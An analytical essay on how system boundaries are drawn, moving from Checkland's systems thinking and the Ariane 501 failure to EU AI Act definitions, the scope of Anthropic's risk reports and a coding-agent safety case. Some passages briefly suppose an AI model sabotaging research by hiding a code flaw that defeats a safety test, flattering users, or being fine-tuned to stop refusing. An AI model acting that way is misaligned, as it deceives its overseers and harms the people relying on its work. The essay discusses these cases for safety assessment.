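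Stakeholders affect these decisions. The standard defines them as people or organisations with a right, share, claim or interest in a system, and says development starts from their needs. It also notes that their interests may conflict with each other or with the system. For an airport, the airlines may want more landings and the people living nearby may want to sleep. Engineers who take the residents' needs seriously will find it hard to leave the night flight paths out of the study. But whether a new flight path wakes people up doesn't depend on who chose to include it, and can be measured with microphones and sleep records.

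The standard supports the boundary claim in the working language of the people Checkland described as hard thinkers. But none of this commits anyone to the no-systems claim. A moderate realist can say that there were many systems around the airport and that the project had to pick one.

### How far Checkland was right about engineers

Checkland's central claim is largely true of the people who answered the survey. Of the 59 respondents, 49 thought that systems exist or can exist in the real world, and 44 thought that they can exist there without anyone observing or thinking about them. The same view appeared in the old handbook and remains in the 2019 definitions where they cover physical systems. Only ten respondents said that systems are ultimately conceptual constructs. Reynolds and Holwell report that as the agreed view among systems practitioners, but they may have had a different group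 in mind.

Checkland's account is less accurate about what engineers do with that belief. He said that hard thinkers characterise a system by its objectives, but only 17 of the 59 respondents made a defined purpose essential to a system. This partly reflects the breadth of the question. Two Fellows added that engineered systems do have goals, whereas people only read goals into natural ones. An engineer can think that a river has no purpose and still begin a dam project by asking for the project's objectives. The survey therefore doesn't show whether engineers accept a client's objectives as readily as Checkland and Thomas accepted "a system to carry out the project" in the Concorde study.

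The answers about boundaries fit Checkland's picture worst. Only six people thought there is always a correct boundary to discover. But Checkland's definition of hard thinking requires only the belief that the world contains systems, which most of these engineers hold, and not the belief that those systems have predetermined boundaries. The survey therefore supports what he strictly said, but not the common caricature of an engineer who never notices that someone chose the boundary.

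The survey cannot show whether engineers have changed since Checkland left ICI, because nobody asked the same questions in 1969. It also measures what engineers say when asked to reflect, whereas Checkland was describing what they take for granted at work. An engineer could tick the box for discovering and choosing boundaries and still treat the boundary on an inherited diagram as a fact about the machine. To find out how often that happens, someone would have to watch engineers on a project and see whether they ever redraw the boundary.

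## Ariane 501: a chosen system description that the flight proved wrong

Ariane 5's engineers reused a navigation unit from Ariane 4, along with a description of what the unit had to do. The European Space Agency (ESA) and the French space agency CNES launched the first Ariane 5 rocket from French Guiana on 4 June 1996, with four scientific satellites on board. About 40 seconds later, the rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded.

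*Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996) reports the findings of the independent Inquiry Board that the two agencies appointed. The Board had unusually good evidence. Searchers had recovered both navigation units from the swamp and savanna near the launch pad, and the units' memories still held a record of the fault. When investigators ran the units' software with data from the flight, it failed in the same way.

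### How the navigation units failed

The unit, called an inertial reference system, contains gyroscopes, accelerometers and a computer. It works out which way the rocket is pointing and how it is moving, and sends the results to the main computer, which steers by swivelling the engine nozzles. Ariane 5 carried two identical units, one in use and one on standby.

Before launch, the unit aligns itself by finding the directions of gravity and north, a calculation that gives meaningful results only while the rocket stands still. Ariane 4's engineers let the calculation run for 50 seconds after the unit switched to flight mode. If the countdown stopped in its last few seconds, they could then restart it without repeating the alignment, which took at least 45 minutes. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need the feature, but the project kept it so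 that the two rockets would have the same software.

| Seconds after the command to ignite the main engine | Event |
|---|---|
| −3 | The units enter flight mode and the 50 seconds begin |
| about 7 | The rocket lifts off |
| 36.7 | The standby unit shuts down |
| about 36.75 | The active unit shuts down |
| 39 | The rocket breaks up |
| 47 | The alignment calculation would have ended |

The calculation produced a number called horizontal bias, which is related to the rocket's horizontal velocity. The software converted this number from a 64-bit format, which can hold enormous values, to a 16-bit format, which can hold only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. As a rough illustration, suppose the number rises steadily from zero and passes the limit 30 seconds after lift-off, growing by about 1,100 a second. At a fifth of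 that rate, it would reach only about 8,700 after 40 seconds, well within the limit.

The engineers knew such conversions could fail, and they protected four of the seven variables they identified as at risk. They left the other three, including horizontal bias, unprotected because they wanted to use no more than 80 per cent of the computer's capacity and believed these three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check this belief.

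When the number did not fit, the software reported a fault, stored the details and shut down the processor, as its specification required for any error. This rule makes sense for a random hardware breakdown, because the other unit can take over. But both units were running the same software on the same flight, and the standby unit had already shut down for the same reason. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer processed as flight data. The computer swivelled the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the rocket turned so sharply that the force of the air broke it apart.

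### What the engineers specified and tested

The project treated the inertial unit as equipment that engineers could qualify on its own. Its supplier tested it under harsher environmental conditions than anyone expected on Ariane 5. But the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements, so nobody tested how the unit would behave on that trajectory. Engineers could have done this on the ground by turning the unit on a table and feeding it simulated acceleration signals. According to Lions, this test would have exposed the fault.

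Engineers also simulated complete flights, using much of the rocket's real equipment. They had planned to include the real inertial units but decided in 1992 to use software models instead. They argued that the units would already be qualified as equipment, the test electronics could not produce precise enough signals, and a model can simulate failures that real equipment cannot. The Board accepted these arguments as technically valid, but thought it risky to assume that tests of the unit alone, or its record on Ariane 4, had shown that it would work in the new rocket.

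The project therefore tested the real unit and Ariane 5's trajectory separately. Both were reasonable to test, but the rocket failed because of an interaction between the two.

The Board did not explain why the partners left the trajectory out. In *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calls this a "very strange decision". Ladkin (2005), in *Ariane notes*, draws on a paper by Colin O'Halloran, a member of the Board, to help explain why the unnecessary calculation survived. Programmers had written new code for units with laser gyroscopes, but to requirements inherited from units with mechanical ones. On this account, the project reused an old description of what the unit had to do, and the common view that the engineers had simply reused old code is wrong. O'Halloran adds that when the project adopted these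 requirements, it may have been too early to know that Ariane 5 would not need the feature.

De Dalmau and Gigou explain in *Ariane-5* that the project had also treated each piece of hardware, including any software inside it, as a single item, so engineers studied the software in less detail. After the accident, the project made such software a separate item and made one company responsible for understanding how it worked in both the electronics and the whole launcher.

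### What the partners could choose

The accident suggests a limit on how freely people can choose a system description:

1. The partners chose which conditions to include in the description of the unit.
2. A description without Ariane 5's trajectory was good enough for Ariane 4.
3. On Ariane 5, the missing trajectory mattered, because the velocity it produced shut down both units.
4. Once the rocket had lifted off, it was going to fail however anyone described it.
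5. So the partners could choose the description, but could not choose whether it was good enough for Ariane 5.

Step 4 is about the rocket as built. If the partners had included the trajectory years earlier, somebody would probably have run the missing test and corrected the software. A description can affect what happens, but only through what people do because of it.

The false part was the belief that horizontal bias would stay within its limit. Leaving the trajectory out of the requirements document did not make the document false, just as leaving hills off a street map does not make the map false. Engineers can draw a system's boundary where they like, but they always assume that whatever they leave outside it will not matter for their purpose or will be dealt with elsewhere, and that assumption can be wrong.

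Partners at several contractual levels had jointly decided which variables to protect. This could count as an accommodation in Checkland's terms, a decision they could all live with, but their agreement had no effect on how large the unprotected value became in flight.

### Does the accident reveal the true system?

Constructivists can accept all these facts. They can say that treating the inertial unit as self-contained was less useful than considering it together with the trajectory. This does not make "the unit plus the trajectory" the true system. Someone investigating the project's finances would draw a different boundary, and the explosion would not prove that boundary wrong.

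The dispute over the cause gives constructivists some support. In *Ariane 5*, Nuseibeh (1997) collected several explanations from software researchers. Programmers blamed the unprotected conversion, designers blamed the rule that shut down a working processor, and requirements engineers blamed the unnecessary calculation. Testers blamed the missing tests, and project managers blamed the poor reviews. Nuseibeh considered all these interpretations valid.

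The Board blamed "specification and design errors in the software", along with inadequate analysis and testing. The French computer scientist Gérard Le Lann disagreed in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996). He argues that the software did what its specification required, and that the mistakes lay in system engineering, the work of dividing the launcher into parts and specifying each one. A rocket's sideways speed is a matter of physics, which a programmer does not control. If a circuit with equally little storage had done the conversion, the rocket would still have failed, and Le Lann thinks the Board would then have called it a hardware error.

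Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Put it in the contract*, called the accident a $500 million software error. They wanted programmers to state precisely what each piece of software requires before anyone reuses it. Ladkin (1998) classed the accident as a requirements error, but pointed out that accidents usually have many necessary causes, so removing any one would prevent the accident.

These writers all relied on the Board's account of the physical events, but they disagreed about which of those events to call the cause, and partly about which profession should have prevented the failure. The facts did not settle these disagreements, just as the facts about Concorde did not determine which description of the project Checkland's team should use.

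A realist can reply that we still need to explain why a description is useful. The engineers wanted the unit to do the same job on both rockets, and they described it in much the same way. The description worked on Ariane 4 but failed on Ariane 5 because the new rocket gained horizontal velocity faster. This made a number too large, and both units shut down. A constructivist who says only that the description stopped being useful hasn't explained why.

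The facts also limit which descriptions can be useful. Someone who saw the accident as a random equipment breakdown might add a third identical unit, but it would have shut down like the other two. Le Lann makes the same point about adding more units. Switching off the alignment calculation at lift-off would have prevented the failure. Nuseibeh's five explanations are all useful because each identifies a real step in the failure or a chance to notice it beforehand. An explanation that blamed the weather would not be useful, because the Board found the weather played no part.

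Le Lann's later article, *The Failure of the Satellite launcher Ariane 4.5*, gives the realist another argument. Le Lann says that nobody had ever intended to build a launcher that used Ariane 5's technology and realigned its navigation unit in flight. He calls this launcher "Ariane 4.5" and says that it flew only once. If a system is purely a mental construct, it is hard to say whose construct this one was before the accident. A constructivist can answer that the investigators constructed it afterwards, but they did so to explain an interaction that had happened before anyone had thought of the parts together.

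The realist's reply shows that the interactions were real and that they limit which descriptions are good enough for a given purpose. It does not show that the launcher had one correct boundary. Constructivists can still decline to call the interacting parts a system, as they can with Ashby's pendulums. But they can no longer say that a description's usefulness depends only on people's interests or agreement.

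### Leveson: safety depends on the whole

Leveson studied Ariane 501 and four other spacecraft accidents, and draws a distinction between reliability and safety. A component is reliable if it consistently does what its designers specified. Whether this is safe depends on what it does to the rest of the system. Leveson's argument runs as follows:

1. A component's behaviour is safe or dangerous because of its effects on the system in which it operates.
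2. The same behaviour can have different effects in different systems.
3. So nobody can establish that a component is safe by examining it alone, or by pointing to its safe use elsewhere.

The inertial units were reliable in this sense, because they shut down exactly as specified. Leveson also discusses the Mars Polar Lander, which was probably lost in a similar way. Sensors on the lander's legs normally gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded. Engineers knew this, but it was not in the software requirements. The software probably registered the signal as a landing and switched off the engines 40 metres above the ground. The sensors and the software each worked as designed, and the loss probably resulted from their interaction.

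Leveson's further claim that safe use in another environment "provides no information" about safety in the current one is too strong. Ariane 4's flights gave engineers some evidence that the unit could navigate when horizontal velocity rose slowly. They gave no evidence about faster flights, because the inputs on Flight 501 had never occurred on Ariane 4, as Ladkin (2015) points out in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*. A good record is therefore evidence only for similar conditions, and engineers have to analyse the new system to find out whether its conditions are similar. Leveson asks for this analysis, and it matters for any component built into a new product, including an AI model.

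Of the three claims from the opening section, the boundary claim is closest to Leveson's argument. Engineers can choose to study the inertial unit, the launcher or the whole project, and Leveson warns them not to choose too narrowly. Her own boundary includes budgets, management and the attitudes of the people involved. But her argument would work equally well if the launcher had one natural boundary that engineers had overlooked, so it does not depend on every boundary being a choice.

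The argument doesn't need the device claim, that models of systems are tools for learning and not descriptions. An engineer checking whether a number will exceed 32,767 needs a model that describes the rocket's velocity correctly. The argument also doesn't need the no-systems claim, which fits badly with the idea that safety is a property of a whole. Someone who denies that systems exist could still accept the practical advice by saying that safety depends on how the parts affect one another and their surroundings.

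Which system matters also depends on which losses people want to prevent. The flight was a disaster for the scientists who had built the satellites, but the launch site's arrangements for protecting people on the ground worked. De Dalmau and Gigou report that the debris fell well within the area the safety team had calculated, and that no instrument outside the launch area detected polluting gas at ground level. People decided that losing the satellites and harming people on the ground both mattered, but they had to look at the wreckage and the instruments to find out which had occurred.

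The Board wanted the specification of every mission-critical device to state the limits on its use. For the inertial unit, one limit might have been that horizontal bias must not exceed 32,767 while the alignment calculation is running. Ariane 5's engineers could then have compared this limit with the planned trajectory. But a list of limits helps only if its authors recognise which limits matter and reviewers can find them. The engineers had considered this variable and wrongly judged it safe. The Board found no direct justification for the decision in the source code, and Lions concluded that the quantity of documents had hidden the assumption from outside reviewers.

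## What EU law and developers' reports name as the AI system

Ariane 5's engineers had to write down what their navigation unit was and what conditions it had to work in. Lawmakers and AI developers now have to do the same for AI. The European Union's legislators needed definitions that would fit thousands of products, most of which did not exist yet. A developer has more freedom, because it can begin a report by naming one of its own models.

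### The model, the interface and the system

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. It puts one set of duties on companies that supply or use AI systems and another on companies that supply general-purpose AI models. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the Act's text with recent changes marked. The Act defines an AI system as "a machine-based system" that works with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently do a wide range of tasks, and can become part of many products. The Act's list of definitions has no entry for "AI model" on its own.

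*AI Act Documents* includes recital 97, one of the explanatory statements at the front of the Act, which says that models "do not constitute AI systems on their own" and need further components, such as a user interface. The weights of a language model, the numbers that training adjusts, are therefore not an AI system while stored on a disk, but they become part of one when a company adds a chat window. The European Commission applies the same reasoning to AI agents, which use a model to carry out tasks. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model and counts as an AI system because it usually has some kind of interface.

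This rule helps a company decide whether it has a system, but not where the system ends. Both a simple chat window and an agent that reads a firm's email and pays its invoices qualify. Someone still has to decide whether the agent's system includes the payment software and the clerk who approves large payments. The term "machine-based" suggests that the clerk is outside, whereas the British defence standard from the opening section allows a system to include personnel.

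The line between model and system is also less clear than recital 97 suggests. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 official and technical documents. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model" and related terms, and the definitions often left the boundary between the two unclear. Most official definitions derive from those of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. In 2022 the OECD treated a model as a representation of the system's environment, as a weather model represents the weather, but by 2024 it treated a model as a core component that the system uses to turn inputs into outputs.

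Sun and colleagues note that today's large language models are not obviously models *of* anything, and that people call them models mainly because of their ancestry. Checkland described the models in SSM in almost the same words, but he meant that people use them to ask questions. A language model does the work itself, so a safety argument has to treat it as a working part of the product.

They propose that "model" should mean the trained parameters (also called weights) and the architecture, the arrangement of calculations that uses them. "System" would mean the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. They apply this distinction to several legal disputes. A Chinese court convicted the developers of an app called AlienChat of producing obscene material, and blamed components of the app for drawing that material out of the underlying model. In 2023 Italy's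 data protection authority banned ChatGPT because of how OpenAI had collected and processed personal data for training. It lifted the ban after OpenAI added new disclosures, which changed the service, but the personal data may still have been embedded in the model.

### What the Commission sets and what companies have to find out

The Act gives no simple test for whether a model is general-purpose, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) do. A model probably counts if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, and if it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data typically takes about that many operations.

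The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" for generality and allows exceptions above and below its threshold. In one of its examples, a developer uses 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model that only transcribes speech. The model generates text and its training compute is well over the threshold, but it isn't general-purpose because it can do only one narrow kind of task.

The Commission chose the threshold of 10²³ operations, and nothing special happens inside a model when its training passes that point. How many operations the training took is a matter of fact, which the developer has to estimate from its hardware or from the size of the model and its data. The developer also has to test the model to find out which tasks it can do. How many tasks make a "wide range" is again a choice, and the Commission has not set a number.

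The Commission also had to decide when a changed model is still the same model. It admits that developers' methods make it "difficult to clearly delineate a model and its lifecycle". It treats the large pre-training run, in which the developer builds the model's general abilities from a large amount of data, as the start of the lifecycle. Everything the same developer later does to the result belongs to the same model. The Commission would therefore count one model even if the developer trained it further every month and sold five versions under five names.

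A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model, with a provider's duties, if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk is the Act's term for the large-scale harm that the most advanced models could do, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP carries it. The Commission treats a modification that used more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indicator of significant change.

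The Commission explains that it chose a fraction so as to treat large and small models alike. Training compute is usually proportional to the number of parameters *N* multiplied by the number of training examples *D*, so

*C* = *kND*,

where *k* is a constant. If a company trains a model of the same size on *D*′ further examples, the extra compute is *kND*′, and its share of the original is

*kND*′ / *kND* = *D*′ / *D*.

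For ordinary further training, then, the test is effectively whether the company used more than a third as much data as the original developer. What the model learned from that data doesn't affect the result. A company might use a thousandth of the original compute to train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests. That could greatly change the model's risk while falling far below the one-third threshold.

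The guidelines leave some room to deal with such a company, because they treat the one-third figure only as an indicator of significant change. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes it more bluntly, as the specific circumstance in which a modifier becomes a provider. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) warns that developers may game classification thresholds to reduce their regulatory burden. For instance, a company could stop its training at 30 per cent to stay below the one-third threshold.

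Whether a company becomes a provider can depend on what it knows. Suppose the original developer used 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and another company uses 10²⁵ to modify the model. The limit is a third of the original compute, or 3 × 10²⁵, so the company is well under it. But if the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, and the model carries systemic risk, the guidelines replace the limit with a third of 10²⁵, about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The same modification would then exceed the limit, making the company a provider.

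These rules make more sense as ways of assigning responsibility than as claims about what a model is. The Commission argues that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how another company's modification on this scale will change the systemic risk, so the company that made the change should assess it. That is a good reason to hold that company responsible, but it gives an engineer no reason to think that further training produces a different model only when another company does the training.

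The Commission also leaves out a model's safeguards when it decides whether the model carries systemic risk. A developer whose model passes 10²⁵ FLOP may argue that the model doesn't carry such risk, but not on the grounds that safeguards have already dealt with it. Safeguards, such as a filter on dangerous questions, count only later, as part of the developer's duty to reduce the risk.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models.

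### What changed in July 2026

The first formal amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model are unchanged in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) mainly postponed the detailed requirements for high-risk AI systems, to December 2027 for some categories and August 2028 for others. High-risk systems include some safety components of other products, and the amendment also narrows what counts as a safety component. An AI component has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software that only makes a machine more convenient to use doesn't have a safety function, even in a product that must meet EU safety law.

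The same regulation has another rule about when a system stays the same. If a company lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the new requirements apply, it can keep selling other units of the same "type and model" until it significantly changes the design. "Model" here means what it means for a car, which is confusing in a law that also regulates AI models. The rule works well for machines made in identical copies but is much harder to apply to software that changes every week, because someone has to decide which update was significant.

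Under the Act's older rule on "substantial modification", which the amendments left in place, a change to a high-risk system is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The classification therefore depends partly on paperwork. If two companies made the same change to identical products, it could be a substantial modification only for the company that had not planned for it. Both companies would have to test whether the change affects compliance.

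### What Anthropic's reports cover

Developers also publish their own accounts of risk, and they can define the subject however they like. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has defined it in several ways since 2025. These differences can't be explained by different house styles, because one company wrote all the documents. For the same reason, the documents don't show how other developers define their subject.

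Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* concentrates on evidence from one model, Claude Opus 4, and on one danger, sabotage by the model. It also sets out the conditions under which the same analysis would cover a later model. Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 is likewise about one model. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in February 2026, starts from a threat and then names the relevant models. METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed the part about AI doing research and development, and its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines a conclusion about "Opus 4.6 or less capable Anthropic models".

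Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview went back to covering a single model. The next document, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, gives the results of tests that Anthropic ran before releasing that model. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 has a wider subject. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that the report covers the situation on 15 July 2026, when the company's most capable model was "Model 2", which only its own staff could use.

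| Anthropic document | Models covered | Harms covered | Where the scope ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| *2025 Pilot Risk Report* | Mainly Claude Opus 4 | Sabotage by the model | Leaves out sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear); includes later models only on stated conditions |
| Sabotage report | Claude Opus 4.6 | The model's own actions that contribute to a catastrophe | Leaves out threats that depend on people intending harm |
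| February 2026 report, research section | Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models | Automated research and development | Leaves out more capable models |
| Mythos Preview report | Claude Mythos Preview | The model's own actions that lead to significant harm | Treats future models only in a section on extrapolating to them |
| *System Card* | Claude Opus 4.8 | Many, including weapons, automated AI research and high-stakes misalignment | Reports tests from before release |
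| August 2026 report | Anthropic's models on 15 July 2026, including Model 2 | Three catastrophic threats | Leaves out models released later, such as Opus 5, and lesser harms such as false information |

Most of these documents identify their subject by a product name, such as "Claude Opus 4.6". The name refers at least to a set of weights, but it leaves unclear whether the subject also includes the scaffold, the safeguards or the company that runs the model.

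A correction to the Opus 4.8 card shows why the scaffold matters. Six days after publishing the card, Anthropic changed the description of one test from "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget". Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and a model that reaches its token limit may fail at a task it could otherwise finish. Readers would therefore need to know the correct budget to compare the result with another model's, even though the weights were the same under either description.

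The sabotage report on Opus 4.6 includes sections on how Anthropic monitors its own use of the model and protects the weights from theft. The claim that Opus 4.6 poses no significant risk of sabotage therefore seems to be partly a claim about Anthropic. A thief who copied the weights and ran them on another computer would have the same model by Sun and colleagues' definition, but none of Anthropic's precautions. Applying the report's conclusion to the stolen copy would require a new argument.

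Anthropic wrote separate documents for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, but if both came from the same pre-training run, the Commission would count them as one model at two stages of its lifecycle. Both ways of counting are valid because they serve different purposes. The Commission wants one company to stay responsible throughout the lifecycle, while someone choosing between the two versions wants to know how they differ.

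The February report's "less capable" models are harder to identify, because the phrase makes sense only if Anthropic can rank its models by capability. The company described Model 2 as more capable than another of its models, Mythos 5, in some areas and less capable in others, though slightly more capable overall. Suppose model A scores 80 in programming and 60 in biology, and model B scores 70 in both. If programming and biology count equally, both models average 70. If programming counts double, A averages about 73 and B still averages 70. So whether B is "less capable" than A depends partly on the test results and partly on how someone chooses to weight them.

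### One request under two reports

Suppose a malicious chemist asks a Claude model how to make a nerve agent, and the model gives useful help. The Opus 4.8 system card covers this kind of risk, because Anthropic assessed that model's capabilities in chemical and biological weapons. The risk falls outside the Opus 4.6 sabotage report because the harm depends on a person who intends it, so that report's reassuring conclusion doesn't apply to it.

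The two documents differ here because of their scope, not because they cover different models. A sabotage report on Opus 4.8 with the same scope would also leave out the chemist.

In a variation of the story, nobody wants to hurt anyone, but a model helping with a company's research hides a flaw in the code, which later makes a safety test useless. Unlike the original case, this one clearly falls within the scope of the sabotage report. It also falls under the high-stakes misalignment that the system card covers. If the model only flatters its user, and a bad business plan goes ahead as a result, the harm is a case of sycophancy, which the 2025 pilot report excluded by name.

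The model's weights could be identical in all three examples. Naming the model gives only one of the three things a safety case must specify, and leaves out the use and the surroundings. The chemist and the research team differ in both, so a conclusion about one is little evidence about the other.

### A model that only its developer uses

Anthropic does not plan to release Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A customer who read the system card of every Claude model on sale would therefore not learn about the most capable model Anthropic had in July. Yet Model 2 could affect customers, for example by leaving a hidden flaw in the code of a product they use. The August report includes Model 2 because it covers the company's models on a certain date rather than a product for sale.

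EU law might cover Model 2, depending on how Anthropic uses it. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. But under the Commission's guidelines, a company also puts a model on the market if it uses the model in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights. Model 2 would probably fall outside the definition if Anthropic's staff used it only for experiments, but inside it if they relied on the model to keep a paid service running in the EU.

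The rule on a model's lifecycle could still bring Model 2 under the law. If Model 2 came from the same pre-training run as a model that Anthropic already sells in the EU, the Commission would regard it as part of that model. An inspector could check where Model 2 came from and what people do with it, but the Commission and the courts will have to decide how essential a process has to be.

### One model or each deployment?

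There are good reasons to make the model the standard subject. A developer can supply one model to hundreds of businesses, and it would be wasteful for each of them to test from scratch whether the model can explain how to make a nerve agent. The developer also knows things about the training that its customers don't. The Commission gives this as a reason for the model rules, since businesses that build on a model need to understand what it can do before they can meet their own duties.

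A standard subject also makes comparison possible. If one developer tests a bare model and another tests a model behind several filters, a lower score for the second is not evidence that the model itself is less dangerous. Comparisons over time have the same problem. In its August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". But both its models and its knowledge of them had changed since the previous report, and Axios reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Readers therefore can't take the rise simply as a measure of how much riskier the newest model is.

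Ziosi and colleagues also warn that total risk can rise unnoticed because many developers judge a new model by how much risk it adds to a baseline, which may be their own previous model or a competitor's. If each release were 10 per cent riskier than the one before, every step might look acceptable, but after seven releases the risk would have nearly doubled (1.1⁷ ≈ 1.95). A fixed baseline would reveal the increase, provided everyone kept measuring the same kind of thing.

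But a model by itself doesn't pay invoices or write to customers. Lee, Zhu and colleagues argue in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) that traditional safety cases rely on well-specified boundaries and stable designs. With AI, the risks change when someone trains the model further, gives it a new scaffold or puts it to a new use. Leveson's argument about rocket components also applies. A model that sometimes invents a bank account number does little damage in a chat window, but it could send money to a stranger if it controls the payments.

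Lee and colleagues also note that many organisations build on a model that another company owns and can change without notice, a problem that Ariane's engineers did not have. Their case study is a government tool for evaluating tenders. Suppose a department tests such a tool for three months and finds that it treats small firms fairly. If the supplier then replaces the model, the department's evidence is about a system that no longer exists, even though the department itself has changed nothing.

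Judging every deployment is difficult because there are so many. With 5 models, 20 scaffolds and 100 kinds of use, there are 10,000 combinations, and updating one model replaces 2,000 of them. Nobody will write 10,000 thorough safety cases, so people will have to group similar deployments, and they will need some testing to know which ones are similar enough. Lee and colleagues suggest keeping approved safety cases in a shared registry, with a record of each version, so that oversight bodies can compare systems and trace changes. The registry would make comparison easier only if the people who write the cases describe system boundaries in the same way.

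The model is the better subject for claims about what it can do, because much of that carries over from one product to the next. But it is a poor subject for a claim that a particular use of it is safe. EU law partly reflects both points, since a company that puts its own general-purpose model into its own product must meet the duties for models as well as those for systems.

Having both sets of duties doesn't guarantee that anyone will examine how the parts work together, the kind of check the Ariane project missed. Ziosi and colleagues found "limited guidance" on how to draw boundaries in practice for AI that combines parts from several suppliers. They also found no standard way to list what each part depends on, or to record who is responsible where the parts meet. They trace some of this to general-purpose AI blurring the roles that existing standards assign. For instance, a hospital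 that fine-tunes a model it has bought is partly the model's user and partly its producer. Ziosi and colleagues consider how to draw these boundaries consistently an open problem, and say that regulators, developers, supply-chain experts and standards bodies should work on it.

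## The RobotCorp safety case: one coding agent, several possible systems

A company that builds on another company's model has to draw its own system boundary. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) works through an example for an invented company, RobotCorp.

RobotCorp makes robots that share a workspace with people, for example in car factories and biology laboratories. Its chief executive wants to speed up programming with a coding agent, an AI model that writes changes to software and submits them itself. The agent runs on Gemini 2.5, a Google model from 2025. RobotCorp already has a safety case for code that people write, so the safety case for the agent only has to cover the dangers it adds.

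Four people with backgrounds in safety engineering, decision strategy, autonomous vehicles and philosophy carried out the trial over twelve weeks. They played the expert who writes the safety case and the manager who has to act on it. They mainly wanted to know whether a manager's understanding of a safety case can itself be written down and checked, but to find out, they first had to define the system.

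### What is inside the boundary

The team first planned to let the whole company use the agent, relying on a safety argument that Google DeepMind had published. They found objections to that argument that they could not answer, so they changed the system. They restricted the agent to the programmers who write the robots' software, and they widened the system to include the way RobotCorp develops software and the robots themselves. Barrett and colleagues call the original case "unmakeable" and credit the new definition with making a safety case feasible.

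The final system contains the Gemini 2.5 model as RobotCorp has configured it, the scaffold RobotCorp built around it, and the agent's permissions. It also contains the checks on the agent's code, the safeguards on the robots, and the monitoring of RobotCorp's other computers for attacks by the agent. The environment includes the internet, the law, RobotCorp's corporate departments, and the manager who makes the decision. It also includes the base Gemini 2.5 agent as Google supplies it.

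Gemini 2.5 is therefore both inside and outside the system boundary. RobotCorp is responsible for what the model does with this scaffold and these permissions, but relies on Google for the model itself. This division of responsibility is reasonable, but the base model is no less important to safety, because a flaw in it can still make the agent unsafe.

Widening the boundary also changes what counts as a failure. Suppose the agent writes code that would move a robot arm too fast, but a mechanical limiter holds the arm back. The system has failed if it consists only of the agent, but if it also includes the robot, one layer has failed and the system has worked. Both descriptions are true. The second makes it easier to argue that the system is safe, but only because the limiter is there. In the trial, the new controls existed only as specifications.

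The team also changed what the manager has to decide, from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for more work on the controls and the evidence. The safety case therefore argues that RobotCorp could show the agent to be safe if the controls turned out to work as specified, not that the agent is safe today.

### When an update makes it a different agent

The safety case needs a rule for deciding when RobotCorp is still using the same agent. Barrett and colleagues describe the agent's configuration by its model version, scaffold and set of permissions. Replacing Gemini 2.5 with a later version changes the configuration, and so does giving the agent access to another database.

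The main safety claim is about an agent that persists through updates. It lasts for three months and covers every configuration that RobotCorp uses in that time. After an update, the agent can propose changes but cannot merge them into the product's code until the new configuration has passed its tests. Each test result is evidence about one configuration, and this rule stops anyone from using old results to justify new behaviour. RobotCorp has to count smaller changes than the European Commission does because it wants to know whether its tests still apply.

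RobotCorp can follow its rule only if it knows when the model has changed. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026) records a Google notice, dated 1 December 2026, about withdrawing some models and introducing automatic routing for Gemini 2.5 models. It adds that existing integrations may continue working. If routing sends a request for one model to another, RobotCorp's software could keep running without an error message even though the model, the first item in its configuration, had changed.

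The other difficulty is that the agent might change while all three items stay the same, and this would not trigger a new test. One member of the team, playing the manager, admitted being unsure how far the agent's abilities could grow as it built up context and became familiar with the code and its reviewers.

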